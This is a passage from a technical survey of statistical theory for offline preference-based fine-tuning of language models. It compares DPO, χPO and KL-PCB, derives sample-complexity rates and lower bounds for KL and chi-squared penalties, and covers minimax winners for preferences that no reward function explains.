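| Rare, bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 99.99% | 0.8% |
| Common, poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |

There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the 1,000 pairs. Both reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and the learner may choose either.

Under the wrong one, the bad response's reward is 0.5 higher than the safe response's. DPO multiplies the odds of the bad response over the safe one by e^(0.5/0.032), or about 7.4 million. The safe response was 1,000 times as likely as the bad one under π_ref, so the bad response ends up about 7,400 times as likely as the safe one. The expected true reward falls to 0.0001, compared with 0.25 under π_ref.

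χPO fits the same wrong reward, but the lead of 0.5 only requires φ to be 15.8 higher for the bad response. The safe response has a density ratio of 1.98, for which φ = 2.67. The bad response therefore needs φ = 18.48, which corresponds to a ratio of 15.7 and a probability of 0.0005 × 15.7 ≈ 0.8%. The expected reward is 0.496, only 0.004 less than always giving the safe response.

DPO also makes the safe response much less likely than before training, although annotators preferred it in most of the informative pairs. This happens because both reward functions in the restricted class assign a reward of 1 to a response that never appears in the data, and DPO shifts probability toward that response.

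If the learner happens to choose the right reward function, DPO earns almost 1.0 and χPO only 0.504. If the two functions are equally likely, both methods earn 0.5 on average, so χPO's advantage in this example is protection against the bad outcome.

A larger β would also have protected DPO here. With β ≈ 0.145, DPO gives the safe response 94% of the time and falls only 0.03 short. To rule out this fix, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt on which the safe response is better than the others by only about 0.05 when n = 1,000. With a large β, this margin barely changes DPO's responses. When the data miss both rare responses and the learner picks the wrong reward, DPO's average shortfall over the two prompts is about 0.025 even at its best β, compared with 0.010 for χPO at β = 1/√n.

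The gap widens with more data. At n = 1 million, where the construction uses a margin of 0.025, the shortfall is about 0.006 for DPO and 0.00006 for χPO. Huang and colleagues prove that in this family of problems DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any β, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. DPO with an added supervised term also fails on this construction.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reuses the mixed penalty and also calls KL strictly suboptimal in the worst case. It bases this claim on comparing its own two upper bounds, one with an all-policy coefficient and one with a single-policy coefficient. The two-prompt construction is stronger evidence, because a better proof could tighten an upper bound. The paper adds that the two divergences differ little when the policy class stays close to π_ref. The argument against KL also assumes that the objective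 is expected reward. If developers want a small KL for its own sake, the KL term belongs in the objective, regardless of how poorly it measures uncertainty.

### Where the guarantee is weak

The best β depends on C^π*, which is unknown because it depends on the policy the learner hopes to match. Setting β proportional to 1/√n avoids the need to know C^π*, but the bound then depends on C^π* instead of its square root. In the running example, matching the policy that always gives the third response then takes 2,500 times as many pairs as matching the one that always gives the first, instead of 50 times. Huang and colleagues prove that, for policies derived from a reward class, some value of β gives the better rate for all comparison policies at once, but they do not know how to find that value from data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing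 the data distribution* points out that PEPO's bound requires no such knowledge, though it covers only the tabular setting.

The constants are also far too large for the theorem to predict how much data a real model needs. The explicit version of the bound has a constant of 68. With R_max = V_max = 1, C^π* = 2, δ = 0.05 and a class of only 1,100 policies, the bound on the shortfall drops below 1, the full range of the reward, only after about 5 million pairs, and reaches 0.1 after about 500 million. Raising R_max and V_max to 5 multiplies both sample sizes by about 220 million.

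Some of this growth may come from the proof. The number of pairs grows like e^(4R_max) in the bound for χPO but like e^(R_max) in the one for PEPO, ignoring powers of R_max. But the PEPO bound grows with the square of the number of responses, while the χPO bound grows only linearly when applied to the tabular setting. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* reports a conjecture that some exponential dependence on R_max is unavoidable for offline data.

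The assumption of bounded implicit rewards implies that no policy in Π has a density ratio much above V_max/β, so it may look like an assumption of all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues argue that χPO's target policy already satisfies such a limit, so removing every policy that violates it does no harm. The same argument would fail for DPO, whose target policy can have a density ratio close to exp(R_max/β).

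The limit on ratios is not enough by itself to prove the theorem. Inserting C^π̂ ≤ V_max/β into an all-policy bound gives an error of about √(V_max/β)·ε_stat plus a bias proportional to β. With the best β, this total shrinks only like n^(−1/3). Using the penalty to cancel the learned policy's error improves the rate to n^(−1/2).

In practice, enforcing the assumption would mean checking the implicit rewards of every pair of responses under every policy. Huang and colleagues offer an alternative, χ²-RLHF, that avoids V_max. It fits a separate reward model with values between 0 and R_max, then uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximize the average of

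r̂(x, a) − β·π(a|x)/(π_ref(a|x) + ηπ(a|x)).

The small number η keeps the fraction below 1/η, so a few very large density ratios can't dominate an estimate from a sample of prompts. With the largest value the theorem allows, η = β/(8R_max), a policy that always gives a response outside the support of π_ref still incurs a penalty of 8R_max, more than any reward could offset. The method needs no KL term, because it never converts a policy into a reward, but it does require a second training stage. Its bound has R_max in place of V_max, plus terms for the number of unlabelled prompts and for imperfect optimization.

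χPO's most basic limitation is that it competes only with policies that π_ref covers well. This restriction is severe for language models because the coefficient applies to whole responses. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, a response can become at most 21 times as likely as under π_ref. Over 500 tokens, that allows an average increase of 0.6% in each token's probability. The guarantee can be meaningful for a policy that differs from π_ref at only a few steps, but not for one that differs slightly at every step of a long response.

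Shared features do not improve χPO's guarantee, which depends on C^π* even when the feature-covariance coefficient is much smaller. Some earlier pessimistic methods can exploit such structure, but Huang and colleagues say their techniques appear unable to.

Finally, the penalty measures coverage by π_ref, which is appropriate only if π_ref produced the data. If π_ref often gives a response that the real data source rarely gives, χPO barely penalizes it even though few labels support its estimated reward. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, so this assumption often fails. The theorem also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, though Huang and colleagues have an iterative version for more general preferences.

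### Corrupted and private labels

All of these results assume uncorrupted labels. *SquareχPO* (2025) keeps the mixed penalty but replaces the log loss with the squared difference between the predicted win probability and the label, coded as 1 or 0. This loss, known as the Brier score, never exceeds 1. When a confident prediction contradicts a label, χPO's log loss can reach about 2R_max with clipping and has no upper limit without it, so a few corrupted labels can have much more influence than under the Brier score. IPO also uses a squared loss, but applies it to log-ratios, which have no upper limit.

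The corruption model assumes that each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary wrong distribution. The guarantee for SquareχPO is the χPO bound plus a term proportional to

e^(2R_max)·(V_max/R_max)·√(C^π*)·√α.

With clean labels, this term disappears and the rate is the same as for χPO. If some labels are corrupted, more data does not reduce the term. For R_max = V_max = 1, C^π* = 2 and 1% corrupted labels, it is about 1.0 before the constant factor, so the bound is vacuous. According to the paper, a sharper analysis could probably replace √α with α, which would lower the term to about 0.1.

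Privacy protection also adds errors to labels, but deliberately and at a known rate. Randomized response keeps each annotator's label with probability e^s/(1 + e^s) and otherwise flips it. A smaller s gives stronger privacy. At s = 1, 73% of labels are unchanged. If labels are coded as +1 and −1, flipping shrinks their average by a factor of c = (e^s + 1)/(e^s − 1), which is 2.2 at s = 1. SquareχPO multiplies every label by c, which removes this bias but amplifies the noise. The algorithm therefore needs c² times as many pairs, which is about 4.7 times at s = 1 and 400 times at s = 0.1.

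When labels are both private and corrupted, the error bound depends on which happens first. If corruption comes before the random flipping, the flipping shrinks the false labels along with the uncorrupted ones, and multiplying by c restores both to their original size. False labels added after the flipping have not shrunk, so multiplying by c magnifies them. The corruption term therefore contains √α in the first case and √(αc) in the second, which are 0.10 and 0.45 at s = 0.1 and α = 1%. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the difference is real, but according to the paper it probably is, because a similar separation holds for the simpler problem of estimating an average.

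Labels that flip at random with a known probability are mathematically the same as randomized response, so the guarantee covers them too. According to *SquareχPO*, the error of an earlier robust variant of DPO by Chowdhury and colleagues shrank only as n^(−1/4), even for linear models, and depended on all-policy coverage. SquareχPO improves the rate to n^(−1/2) and needs only single-policy coverage.

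A second version also protects the prompts and responses, assuming a trusted developer sees the raw data. It draws a policy at random with probability proportional to exp(−s·L/8), where L is the total loss, instead of minimizing L. Changing one labelled pair changes L by at most 4, so no single pair can shift these probabilities much. This argument requires a bounded loss. Privacy then multiplies the statistical error by 1 + 1/√s, which is about 4.2 at s = 0.1, compared with 20 for randomized response. Nobody can sample language models this way in practice, so the paper presents the result as a benchmark for future algorithms.

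## Lower bounds and exact rates for KL-regularized objectives

The previous section's case against KL takes expected reward as the goal. If the goal is instead to maximize J_β, which includes the KL penalty, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the maximum can fall from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. The papers that prove this use η = 1/β, so a large η means weak regularization. From here on, π* is the policy that maximizes J_β, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

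### Why small reward errors cost their square

The shortfall in J_β has an exact formula, which appears for instance in work by Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*:

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = β·KL(π̂‖π*).

The KL divergence between two nearby distributions grows with the square of their difference. Near the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another changes the expected reward and the KL penalty by almost equal amounts, so the loss in the objective is only second-order.

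In the running example with β = 0.1, π* gives the third response a probability of 12.4%. If the fitted reward r̂ is 0.02 too high on that response, the learned policy gives it 14.7%, and J_β falls by 0.00024. With half that error, J_β falls by 0.00006, about a quarter as much. Expected reward rises by 0.005 with the larger error and 0.0024 with the smaller one, but the KL penalty rises slightly more in each case.

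Without the KL penalty, a learner that always gives the response with the highest fitted reward can lose as much reward as the error in the fit. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 0.02 and the error is just large enough to reverse their order, the loss is 0.02. Reward errors shrink like 1/√n with sample size n, so the loss shrinks like 1/√n without the penalty and like 1/n with it.

The usual proof for pessimistic methods does not give this improvement. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, trace the problem to a step in which the KL terms cancel, leaving the average of r* − r̂ under π*. This average is linear in the error rather than quadratic, so the proof gives only 1/ε². Heyang Zhao and others had reached 1/ε in 2024, but their analysis required all-policy coverage.

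### KL-PCB

Zhao and colleagues obtain the 1/ε rate under single-policy coverage with the KL-PCB algorithm. Its basic version uses data with a noisy numerical reward for each response instead of a preference. The algorithm fits a reward by least squares, subtracts a penalty Γ(x, a) to get a pessimistic reward r̂, and returns the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(ηr̂).

The penalty is Γ = b·D(x, a), where b² is of order log N/n and N is the number of candidate reward functions. D² measures how much two candidates can differ on one response while being close on the data. It is the maximum, over all pairs of candidates, of their squared difference on that response divided by their mean squared difference under π_ref. With one prompt and unrestricted rewards, D² is 1/π_ref(a), which is 2, 2.04 and 100 for the three responses in the running example.

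For small enough ε, KL-PCB comes within ε of the best J_β with high probability when n is of order

η·D²_π*·log N/ε,

up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient D²_π* is the average of D² over responses from π*. In the running example with η = 10 it is 14, while the all-policy version, which takes the largest D², is 100.

The proof starts from a bound that holds with or without pessimism. The shortfall is at most η times the average of (r* − r̂)² under some policy between π* and π̂, namely the optimal policy for a mixture of r* and r̂. Nobody knows which mixture, and this is why the 2024 analysis needed coverage of every policy. Pessimism removes the difficulty, because r̂ then never exceeds r*. As the mixture moves from r* towards r̂, the policy shifts probability away from the responses that r̂ underestimates most, and those have the largest squared errors. The average squared error is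 therefore largest at π* itself. (In the algebra, this becomes the fact that a variable that is never positive cannot be positively correlated with its own square.)

This also explains why, in the earlier calculation for DPO, overestimating the third response's reward by 0.5 lowered J_β by 0.18, while underestimating it lowered J_β by only 0.013. An underestimate can at worst remove the response from the policy, so the loss is at most β·log(1/(1 − 0.124)), however large the error.

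### The matching lower bound

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Let C* be a limit on the maximum density ratio of π* to π_ref. For η above 2.8 and C* between 2 and e^(η/4), every algorithm needs at least a constant times

min{η/ε, 1/ε²}·C*·log N

samples on some problem, once ε is small enough. Earlier lower bounds contained either the coverage coefficient or the factor η·log N/ε, but not their product.

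With η = 10 and ε = 0.01, η/ε is 1,000 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so the smaller term is 1,000. The theorem allows C* up to 12.2 at this η, and for C* = 12 the requirement is of order 12,000·log N. The two terms are equal when ε = 1/η = β, so the fast rate applies only when ε is smaller than β. At η = 1,000, η/ε would be 100,000, and the slow term of 10,000 would be the smaller one.

The hard problems have two responses per prompt. The reference policy gives the rare response a probability of only 1/C*, and that response's reward is either 0.5 + δ or 0.5 − δ, independently for each prompt. The common response has a known reward of 0.5 − log(C* − 1)/η, so the rare response's higher reward almost exactly offsets its rarity. As a result, π* gives each response roughly half the probability, and the sign before δ determines which gets more.

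For C* = 12, η = 10 and δ = 0.09, the common response has a reward of 0.26, and π* gives the rare response either 71% or 29%. A learner that cannot distinguish the two cases does best by giving it 50%, which loses about 0.01 either way. The standard error of the rare response's average reward falls to 0.09 after about 30 observations, which take about 360 samples per prompt. Halving δ quadruples the number of samples needed but cuts the loss to a quarter, so the number grows like 1/ε. With much weaker regularization, π* almost always gives the better response, giving each response 50% loses about δ/2, and the number of samples grows like 1/ε² again. The factor log N comes from the 2^S reward functions that S prompts with independent signs allow. The formula gives 12,000·log 2 ≈ 8,300 samples per prompt, far more than 360, so it is better for predicting how the requirement scales than for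 computing it.

The upper bound depends on D²_π* and the lower bound on C*, and neither coefficient bounds the other. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where π_ref rarely produces the third. At η = 10, the maximum density ratio of π* is about 11,000, but D²_π* is only about 3 because the rewards of the first two responses determine the reward of the third. KL-PCB therefore needs far fewer samples in this example than the lower bound might suggest. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to the worst problem with a given C*. In another example, D²_π* exceeds C* by a factor on the order of the number of features.

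### How the number of responses matters

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close this gap for problems in which every response has its own unrelated reward. With S prompts and A responses, they let KL-PCB base each penalty on how often the response appears in the data. The shortfall is then of order

- ηSAC*/n if η² is below about n/(SAC*)
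- √(SAC*/n) if η² is above it.

The lower bounds match the upper bounds in both cases, up to logarithmic factors. For one prompt, three responses, C* = 12 and η = 10, the rate changes at about 3,600 samples, after which the shortfall decreases as 1/n. In the same setting, the 2025 analysis of KL-PCB gives a bound larger by a factor of SA.

The factor A is surprising because Rashidinejad and colleagues' lower bound for ordinary bandits has no such factor. Under strong regularization, π* spreads its probability over many responses, so the learner must estimate all their rewards. If π_ref is uniform, each response gets n/A samples, and rewards that differ by about √(A/n) are hard to tell apart. Each mistake lowers the objective by about η/n, and the number of mistakes is proportional to A.

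Under weak regularization, the factor A arises for a different reason. Suppose 100 of 300 responses are equally good, the rest are worse, and π_ref is uniform. A learner without regularization can aim for any one of the good responses, and the policy that always gives it has a density ratio of 300. A KL penalty, however weak, spreads π* over all 100, so C* is 3. The problem is no easier, but its coverage coefficient is 100 times smaller. The factor A compensates for this, so part of the dependence on A reflects how C* measures difficulty.

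For text generation, A is so large that neither bound is useful without a restricted reward class. Ji and colleagues also assume numerical rewards, so their matching bounds do not directly apply to preference labels.

### Chi-squared and forward KL penalties

The penalty's curvature determines how much coverage the learner needs. The penalty is again the average of f(z) under π_ref, where z = π/π_ref. Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove that if the second derivative of f is at least α everywhere, a learner without pessimism needs only about η·log N/(αε) samples, and that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. This bound contains no coverage coefficient. The chi-squared divergence meets the condition with α = 1, but KL does not, because its second derivative, 1/z, approaches zero as z grows.

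An error in the fitted reward changes the policy more under KL than under a pure chi-squared penalty. In the running example with η = 10, raising the third response's fitted reward by 0.1 increases its probability from 12% to 28% under KL, but only from 3.9% to 4.9% under chi-squared. Under the chi-squared penalty, a response that π_ref rarely gives can gain little probability, so an error in its reward does little damage.

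The sample requirement depends on coverage again if the goal is expected reward. The guarantee for the penalized objective then allows an extra shortfall of up to β(C^π − 1)/2 against a comparison policy π, where C^π is the L1 coverage coefficient. Choosing β to balance this shortfall against the error in the penalized objective requires a number of samples proportional to C^π/ε², as for χPO.

Simulations with two responses agreed with the predicted 1/n rate for both penalties. Zhao and colleagues also tested the methods on handwritten digits, with images as prompts and the ten digit labels as responses. Under KL, the choice of reference policy considerably affected the shortfall until the sample was large, whereas under chi-squared the effect vanished at moderate sample sizes.

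Some fine-tuning methods use the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π), which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to responses that π_ref gives. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove the first 1/ε rates for this regularizer, again with numerical rewards and a pessimistic algorithm. They use a convexity inequality to bound the shortfall by half of itself plus a term that depends only on π* and the squared reward errors. The proof for reverse KL does not carry over because the average squared error need not be largest at π*.

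| Penalty | Second derivative of f | Weight on squared reward error | Order of samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | 1 | η·log N/ε |
| Reverse KL, with pessimism | 1/z | z | η·D²_π*·log N/ε |
| Forward KL, with pessimism | 1/z² | z² | η·C*·D²_π*·log N/ε |

The weights apply to averages under π_ref, with z measured at π*. Forward KL has the least curvature at high ratios and needs the most coverage. It also allows high ratios. In the running example with η = 10, its optimal policy is about (0.25, 0.10, 0.65), which makes the rare third response 65 times as likely as it is under π_ref.

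When every response has its own reward, the upper bound on the sample size for forward KL is of order η(C*)²SA/ε, and the lower bound is of order ηSA/ε. The lower bound uses a uniform π_ref, so the correct dependence on C* is still unknown. The slow rate returns here too when regularization is weak. The algorithm has a 1/ε² guarantee that does not depend on η, and for two responses no method can achieve a shortfall below the order of min{η/n, 1/√n}.

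### Preference labels

The 2025 paper extends its results to preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Maximum likelihood replaces least squares, and D² now ignores differences between candidates that are constant across a prompt's responses. The pessimistic reward only has to lie below the true one after a constant shift for each prompt, which leaves the policy unchanged. The number of samples needed is again of order 1/ε under single-policy coverage, with a lower bound of order ηC*·log N/ε for small ε. Chi-squared regularization again needs neither pessimism nor a coverage coefficient.

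Preferences still carry less information than numerical rewards. In the hard problem with C* = 12 and δ = 0.09, only 15% of pairs compare the rare response with the common one, and the rare response wins either 58% or 54% of those comparisons. Reaching the same certainty takes about 3,300 pairs, compared with 360 observed rewards, so the constant is about nine times larger even though the rate is the same.

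### Why KL can be both sufficient and too weak

Huang and colleagues proved that on some problems DPO's shortfall in expected reward shrinks no faster than 1/log n, whatever the value of β. This seems to conflict with a 1/ε guarantee for KL regularization, especially since that guarantee does not require pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plain policy proportional to π_ref·exp(ηr̂) also comes within ε of the best J_β with a number of pairs proportional to 1/ε. The proof uses the fact that KL regularization limits density ratios to e^η, even if r̂ is badly wrong.

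Without pessimism, the bound has a factor of e^η, about 22,000 at η = 10, in place of KL-PCB's D²_π*, which is 14 in the running example. Pessimism therefore improves the dependence on η and coverage, while the 1/ε rate comes from the curvature of the objective.

The factor e^η also explains the slow rate for expected reward. A policy close to optimal on J_β can still fall short in expected reward by β times the comparison policy's KL, so the learner has to lower β as data accumulate. Ignoring constants and log N, keeping the bound ηe^η/n at 0.01 allows η ≈ 7.2 with a million pairs and η ≈ 13.5 with a billion, so a thousand times more data only about halves β. The remaining shortfall shrinks like 1/log n, which matches the rate in the lower bound by Huang and colleagues.

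With explicit pessimism, β can shrink much faster. If r̂ never exceeds r*, then for any comparison policy π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π[r* − r̂] + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The bound has no term for the coverage of π̂, so β can decrease at a rate of 1/√n. The claim that KL is too weak applies when the KL penalty is the only protection against reward errors, as in DPO.

In the previous section's four-response example, with 1,000 samples and β ≈ 0.032, DPO could give a rare, worthless response 99.99% of the time. KL-PCB, using rewards instead of preferences and δ = 0.05, would subtract about 14 from the fitted reward of each rare response and nothing from that of the safe one. It would then almost always give the safe response, for an expected reward of 0.5. Its J_β would still be 0.28 below the best possible, because π* concentrates on the rare good response, and 1,000 samples give almost no information about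 that response. The 1/ε theorem gives no useful guarantee at this sample size, and KL-PCB avoids DPO's failure only because of its pessimism.

Even for expected reward, the rate depends on which problems the theorem covers. Kang evaluates only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest and proves that the expected loss falls exponentially with n, so about log(1/ε) comparisons suffice to reach an expected loss of ε. The theorem assumes that, under every candidate reward, the best response to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. This assumption excludes ties and the hard problems above, in which the gap shrinks as n grows. The loss can also fall extremely slowly, though still exponentially, if π_ref rarely gives the best response.

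## Preferences that no reward function explains

The guarantees so far assume that every response has a reward, and those for preference data also assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. A group's combined preferences can violate both assumptions even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. A reward that explained this would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the data compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair.

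In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if there are no such majority cycles. The Bradley–Terry model is more restrictive because its rewards also determine the win rates. Under this model, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If A actually beat C only 73% of the time, there would be no cycle, but no Bradley–Terry reward could match all three rates.

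They also prove that, with at least three annotators, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their model, each annotator builds a ranking by choosing responses one at a time, with probability proportional to a quality score. With three annotators, three responses and equal scores, the chance of a cycle is only 5.6%. A new annotator's choices under this ranking model follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the result is limited evidence against reward models. The cycles come from treating the majority votes of a small panel as the target. Lasting disagreement between groups, as in the example above, is a more serious problem because adding annotators does not remove it.

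Experiments provide some indirect evidence. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, used the same data and starting network to train a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner. On reasoning tasks, the pairwise model was more accurate, with 80.7% against the reward model's 74.2% for a 2-billion-parameter network and 94.8% against 87.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy in the other categories was similar. Cycles need not be the reason for the difference, since having both answers as input may make errors easier to detect.

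### The minimax winner

A general preference model allows any win probabilities P(a beats b), provided that P(a beats b) and P(b beats a) sum to one. The margin ℓ(a, b) = 2P(a beats b) − 1 rescales these probabilities to run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. For two policies, ℓ(π, π′) is the average margin when both answer the same prompt.

Without rewards there may be no best response, but there is still a policy that no other policy beats on average. This policy, called the minimax winner, maximizes its margin against its worst rival:

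π_MW = argmax over π of min over π′ of ℓ(π, π′).

In the cycle above, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives C. The minimax winner gives each response a third of the time and ties with every other policy.

The duality gap measures how far a policy π̂ is from this ideal:

DG(π̂) = max over π of ℓ(π, π̂) − min over π of ℓ(π̂, π).

Swapping the two policies reverses the sign of the margin, so the gap is twice the best rival's margin over π̂. If the gap is ε, no rival wins more than 1/2 + ε/4 of its comparisons with π̂. The policy that always gives A has a gap of 2/3.

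### Why data on the winner are not enough

Under the Bradley–Terry model, pessimistic methods need coverage of only the comparison policy. Huang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 7.1 that this coverage is not enough for general preferences. They construct two problems that have the same data distribution and in which some minimax winner has a maximum density ratio of at most 2. For any algorithm and any number of pairs, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, even if the algorithm is given the two possible preference functions in advance.

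The construction has one prompt and four responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C or D. Any two of A, B and C tie in both problems, so the problems differ only in comparisons with D.

| Comparison | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against D | tie | D always wins |
| B against D | D always wins | tie |
| C against D | C always wins | D always wins |

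Always giving A is a minimax winner in the first problem, and always giving B is one in the second. The data compare only A and B, and each wins with probability 1/2 in both problems, so no algorithm can tell the problems apart, however much data it has.

Choosing A gives a gap of 0 in the first problem and 2, the largest possible, in the second. Choosing B does the reverse. Mixing the two equally gives a gap of 1 in both, because D then wins 75% of comparisons. For a policy with probabilities π(A) to π(D), the gaps are

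- 2·max{π(B) − π(C), π(D), 0} in the first problem
- 2·(π(A) + π(C)) in the second.

These two gaps always sum to at least 1, so every algorithm has an expected gap of at least 1/2 on at least one of the problems, which is a stronger bound than the theorem's 1/8. The policy (0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has a gap of exactly 1/2 on both.

This situation cannot arise if a reward function explains the preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses that tie have equal rewards, so they do equally well against any third response. If the data cover the best response, comparisons among covered responses are then enough to find it. With general preferences, A and B can tie but do very differently against D, so confirming that either is a winner requires data on D.

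### Covering every rival

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, had found the same difficulty in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In their example, each player has two actions, and the data reveal three of the four payoffs (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) but not whether the fourth is 0 or 1. Changing the fourth payoff moves the equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating) to the opposite corner of the payoff table, so no algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.25. Huang and colleagues needed a new construction because swapping the players must reverse the payoffs when they represent preferences, and in this game it does not.

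Cui and Du propose a stronger condition, unilateral coverage. The data must cover every pair of strategies in which at least one player follows the equilibrium, whatever the other does. They prove that a pessimistic algorithm succeeds under this condition, and that leaving even one such pair uncovered can make learning impossible. For preferences, Huang and colleagues define the corresponding coefficient as

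C_uni = max of π(a|x)·π_MW(b|x) / (π_ref(a|x)·π_ref(b|x)),

where the maximum is over all rival policies π, prompts x and responses a and b.

In a game, unilateral coverage can be much weaker than covering every combination of actions, because the data can include each action and still lack a particular combination. Preference data lack this advantage when both responses are drawn independently from π_ref. The coefficient is then at least as large as the highest density ratio of any candidate policy, so a bound on it implies all-policy coverage. In the running example, π_ref gives the rarest response 1% of the time. If the first response is the minimax winner, C_uni is 2 × 100 = 200, compared with 2 for the winner alone.

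### Iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm with a weaker requirement. Iterative χPO first fits a margin function ℓ̂ to the labels by least squares. It then improves a policy by self-play, starting from π_ref. In each round it samples a response from the current policy and uses the fitted margin against that response as a reward. It then uses regression to find a policy that approximately maximizes this reward, minus χPO's mixed chi-squared and KL penalty and a further penalty for moving away from the current policy. It outputs an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The algorithm needs m unlabelled pairs from π_ref as well as the n labelled ones, but no new labels.

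Write Π_K for the policies whose chi-squared divergence from π_ref is at most K on every prompt. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the guarantee is

DG(π̂) ≲ min over K ≥ 1 of {s(π̂, K) + K·(V_max/√m + 1/√n)},

where V_max again limits the implicit rewards. The term s(π̂, K) is the best margin that any rival achieves over π̂ minus the best margin that a rival in Π_K achieves. It is small if some well-covered rival is almost as strong as the strongest one.

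Suppose there are thousands of bad answers that π_ref gives only occasionally, each of which loses to every common answer. C_uni is then enormous, because some rival could give one of these answers every time. But such a rival would be weak, so s(π̂, K) can be zero for a small K. In the two impossible problems, the strongest rival to an equal mixture of A and B always gives D and wins by a margin of 1/2, while every covered rival ties. The extra term therefore stays at 1/2 however large n is, which is consistent with Theorem 7.1.

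This condition is hard to check in advance because it depends on the learned policy. If a fixed K makes the extra term zero, the bound requires a number of pairs proportional to K²/ε². (The paper's discussion gives K/ε², but the theorem does not support this.) Like SPAC, the algorithm needs a policy class that contains the exact solution of every possible update.

### Games with a KL penalty

Ye and colleagues study a different goal, in which each policy pays a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref. The payoff to π against π′ is

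P(π beats π′) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref).

This game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*. Their offline method resembles FREEHAND, with a class 𝒫 of preference models in place of rewards. It chooses the policy with the best worst case over all rivals and all models whose predictions on the training pairs are close to the maximum-likelihood fit. The shortfall is at most

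4√(2·C·log(|𝒫|/δ)/n),

where C compares a model's error on pairs made up of π* and any rival with its error on the data.

The search over rivals makes the method even harder to run on a language model than FREEHAND, and Ye and colleagues treat it as purely theoretical. They also doubt that fixed data can provide the coverage the method needs. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, one of which would have supplied the data for training the other. This divergence implies an L1 coverage coefficient of at least e^456, or about 10^198. A restricted class of preference models could make C much smaller, but nobody has shown that it does.

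Two papers from 2026 remove the pessimism. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, fit the payoffs by least squares and return the equilibrium of the fitted game. They still assume unilateral coverage and consider only policies on the support of π_ref. With η = 1/β, they prove that the duality gap of the regularized game is of order

(η + η³)·C_uni·log|𝒢|/n,

where 𝒢 is the class of payoff functions and C_uni is now a coefficient that depends on this class.

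The 1/n rate again comes from the curvature of the KL penalty. The new step shows that the learned policies stay close to the equilibrium, without assuming that the data cover them. Errors in the fitted payoffs interact with changes in both players' policies. Because the game is zero-sum, these interactions enter the two players' conditions with opposite signs and cancel. The remaining errors are on pairs in which one player follows the true equilibrium, and unilateral coverage controls these.

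Zhang and colleagues also replace the exact equilibrium calculation with T rounds of self-play on the fitted game, which adds an error proportional to η/√T. With the constants in their proof, reducing this error to 0.1 at β = 0.1 takes about 5.8 million rounds.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) allows any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. Chen and Zhang object that unilateral coverage is circular, because checking it requires knowing the equilibrium. Their condition requires the data to cover every case in which one player deviates while the others follow π_ref, which is known. For preference pairs sampled from π_ref, this is equivalent to all-policy coverage. They keep the 1/n rate, but with a factor of e^(ηM) for M players, or about 500 million for two players at β = 0.1. The factor comes from converting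 coverage of π_ref into coverage of the learned policies.

Chen and Zhang's proof relies on the players choosing independently, which makes the first-order errors cancel. Computing an equilibrium with independent choices is intractable in general, so they also analyze a faster algorithm whose output correlates the players' choices. The errors then no longer cancel, and the rate slows to 1/√n. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the fast rate to zero-sum games with several steps.

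| Method | Goal | What the data must cover | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative χPO | Unregularized | A nearly strongest rival to π̂ | K/√n |
| Ye and colleagues | KL-regularized | π* against every rival | √(C/n) |
| Zhang and colleagues | KL-regularized | π* against every rival | (η + η³)·C_uni/n |
| Chen and Zhang, two players | KL-regularized | π_ref against every rival | η·e^(2η)·C_uni/n |

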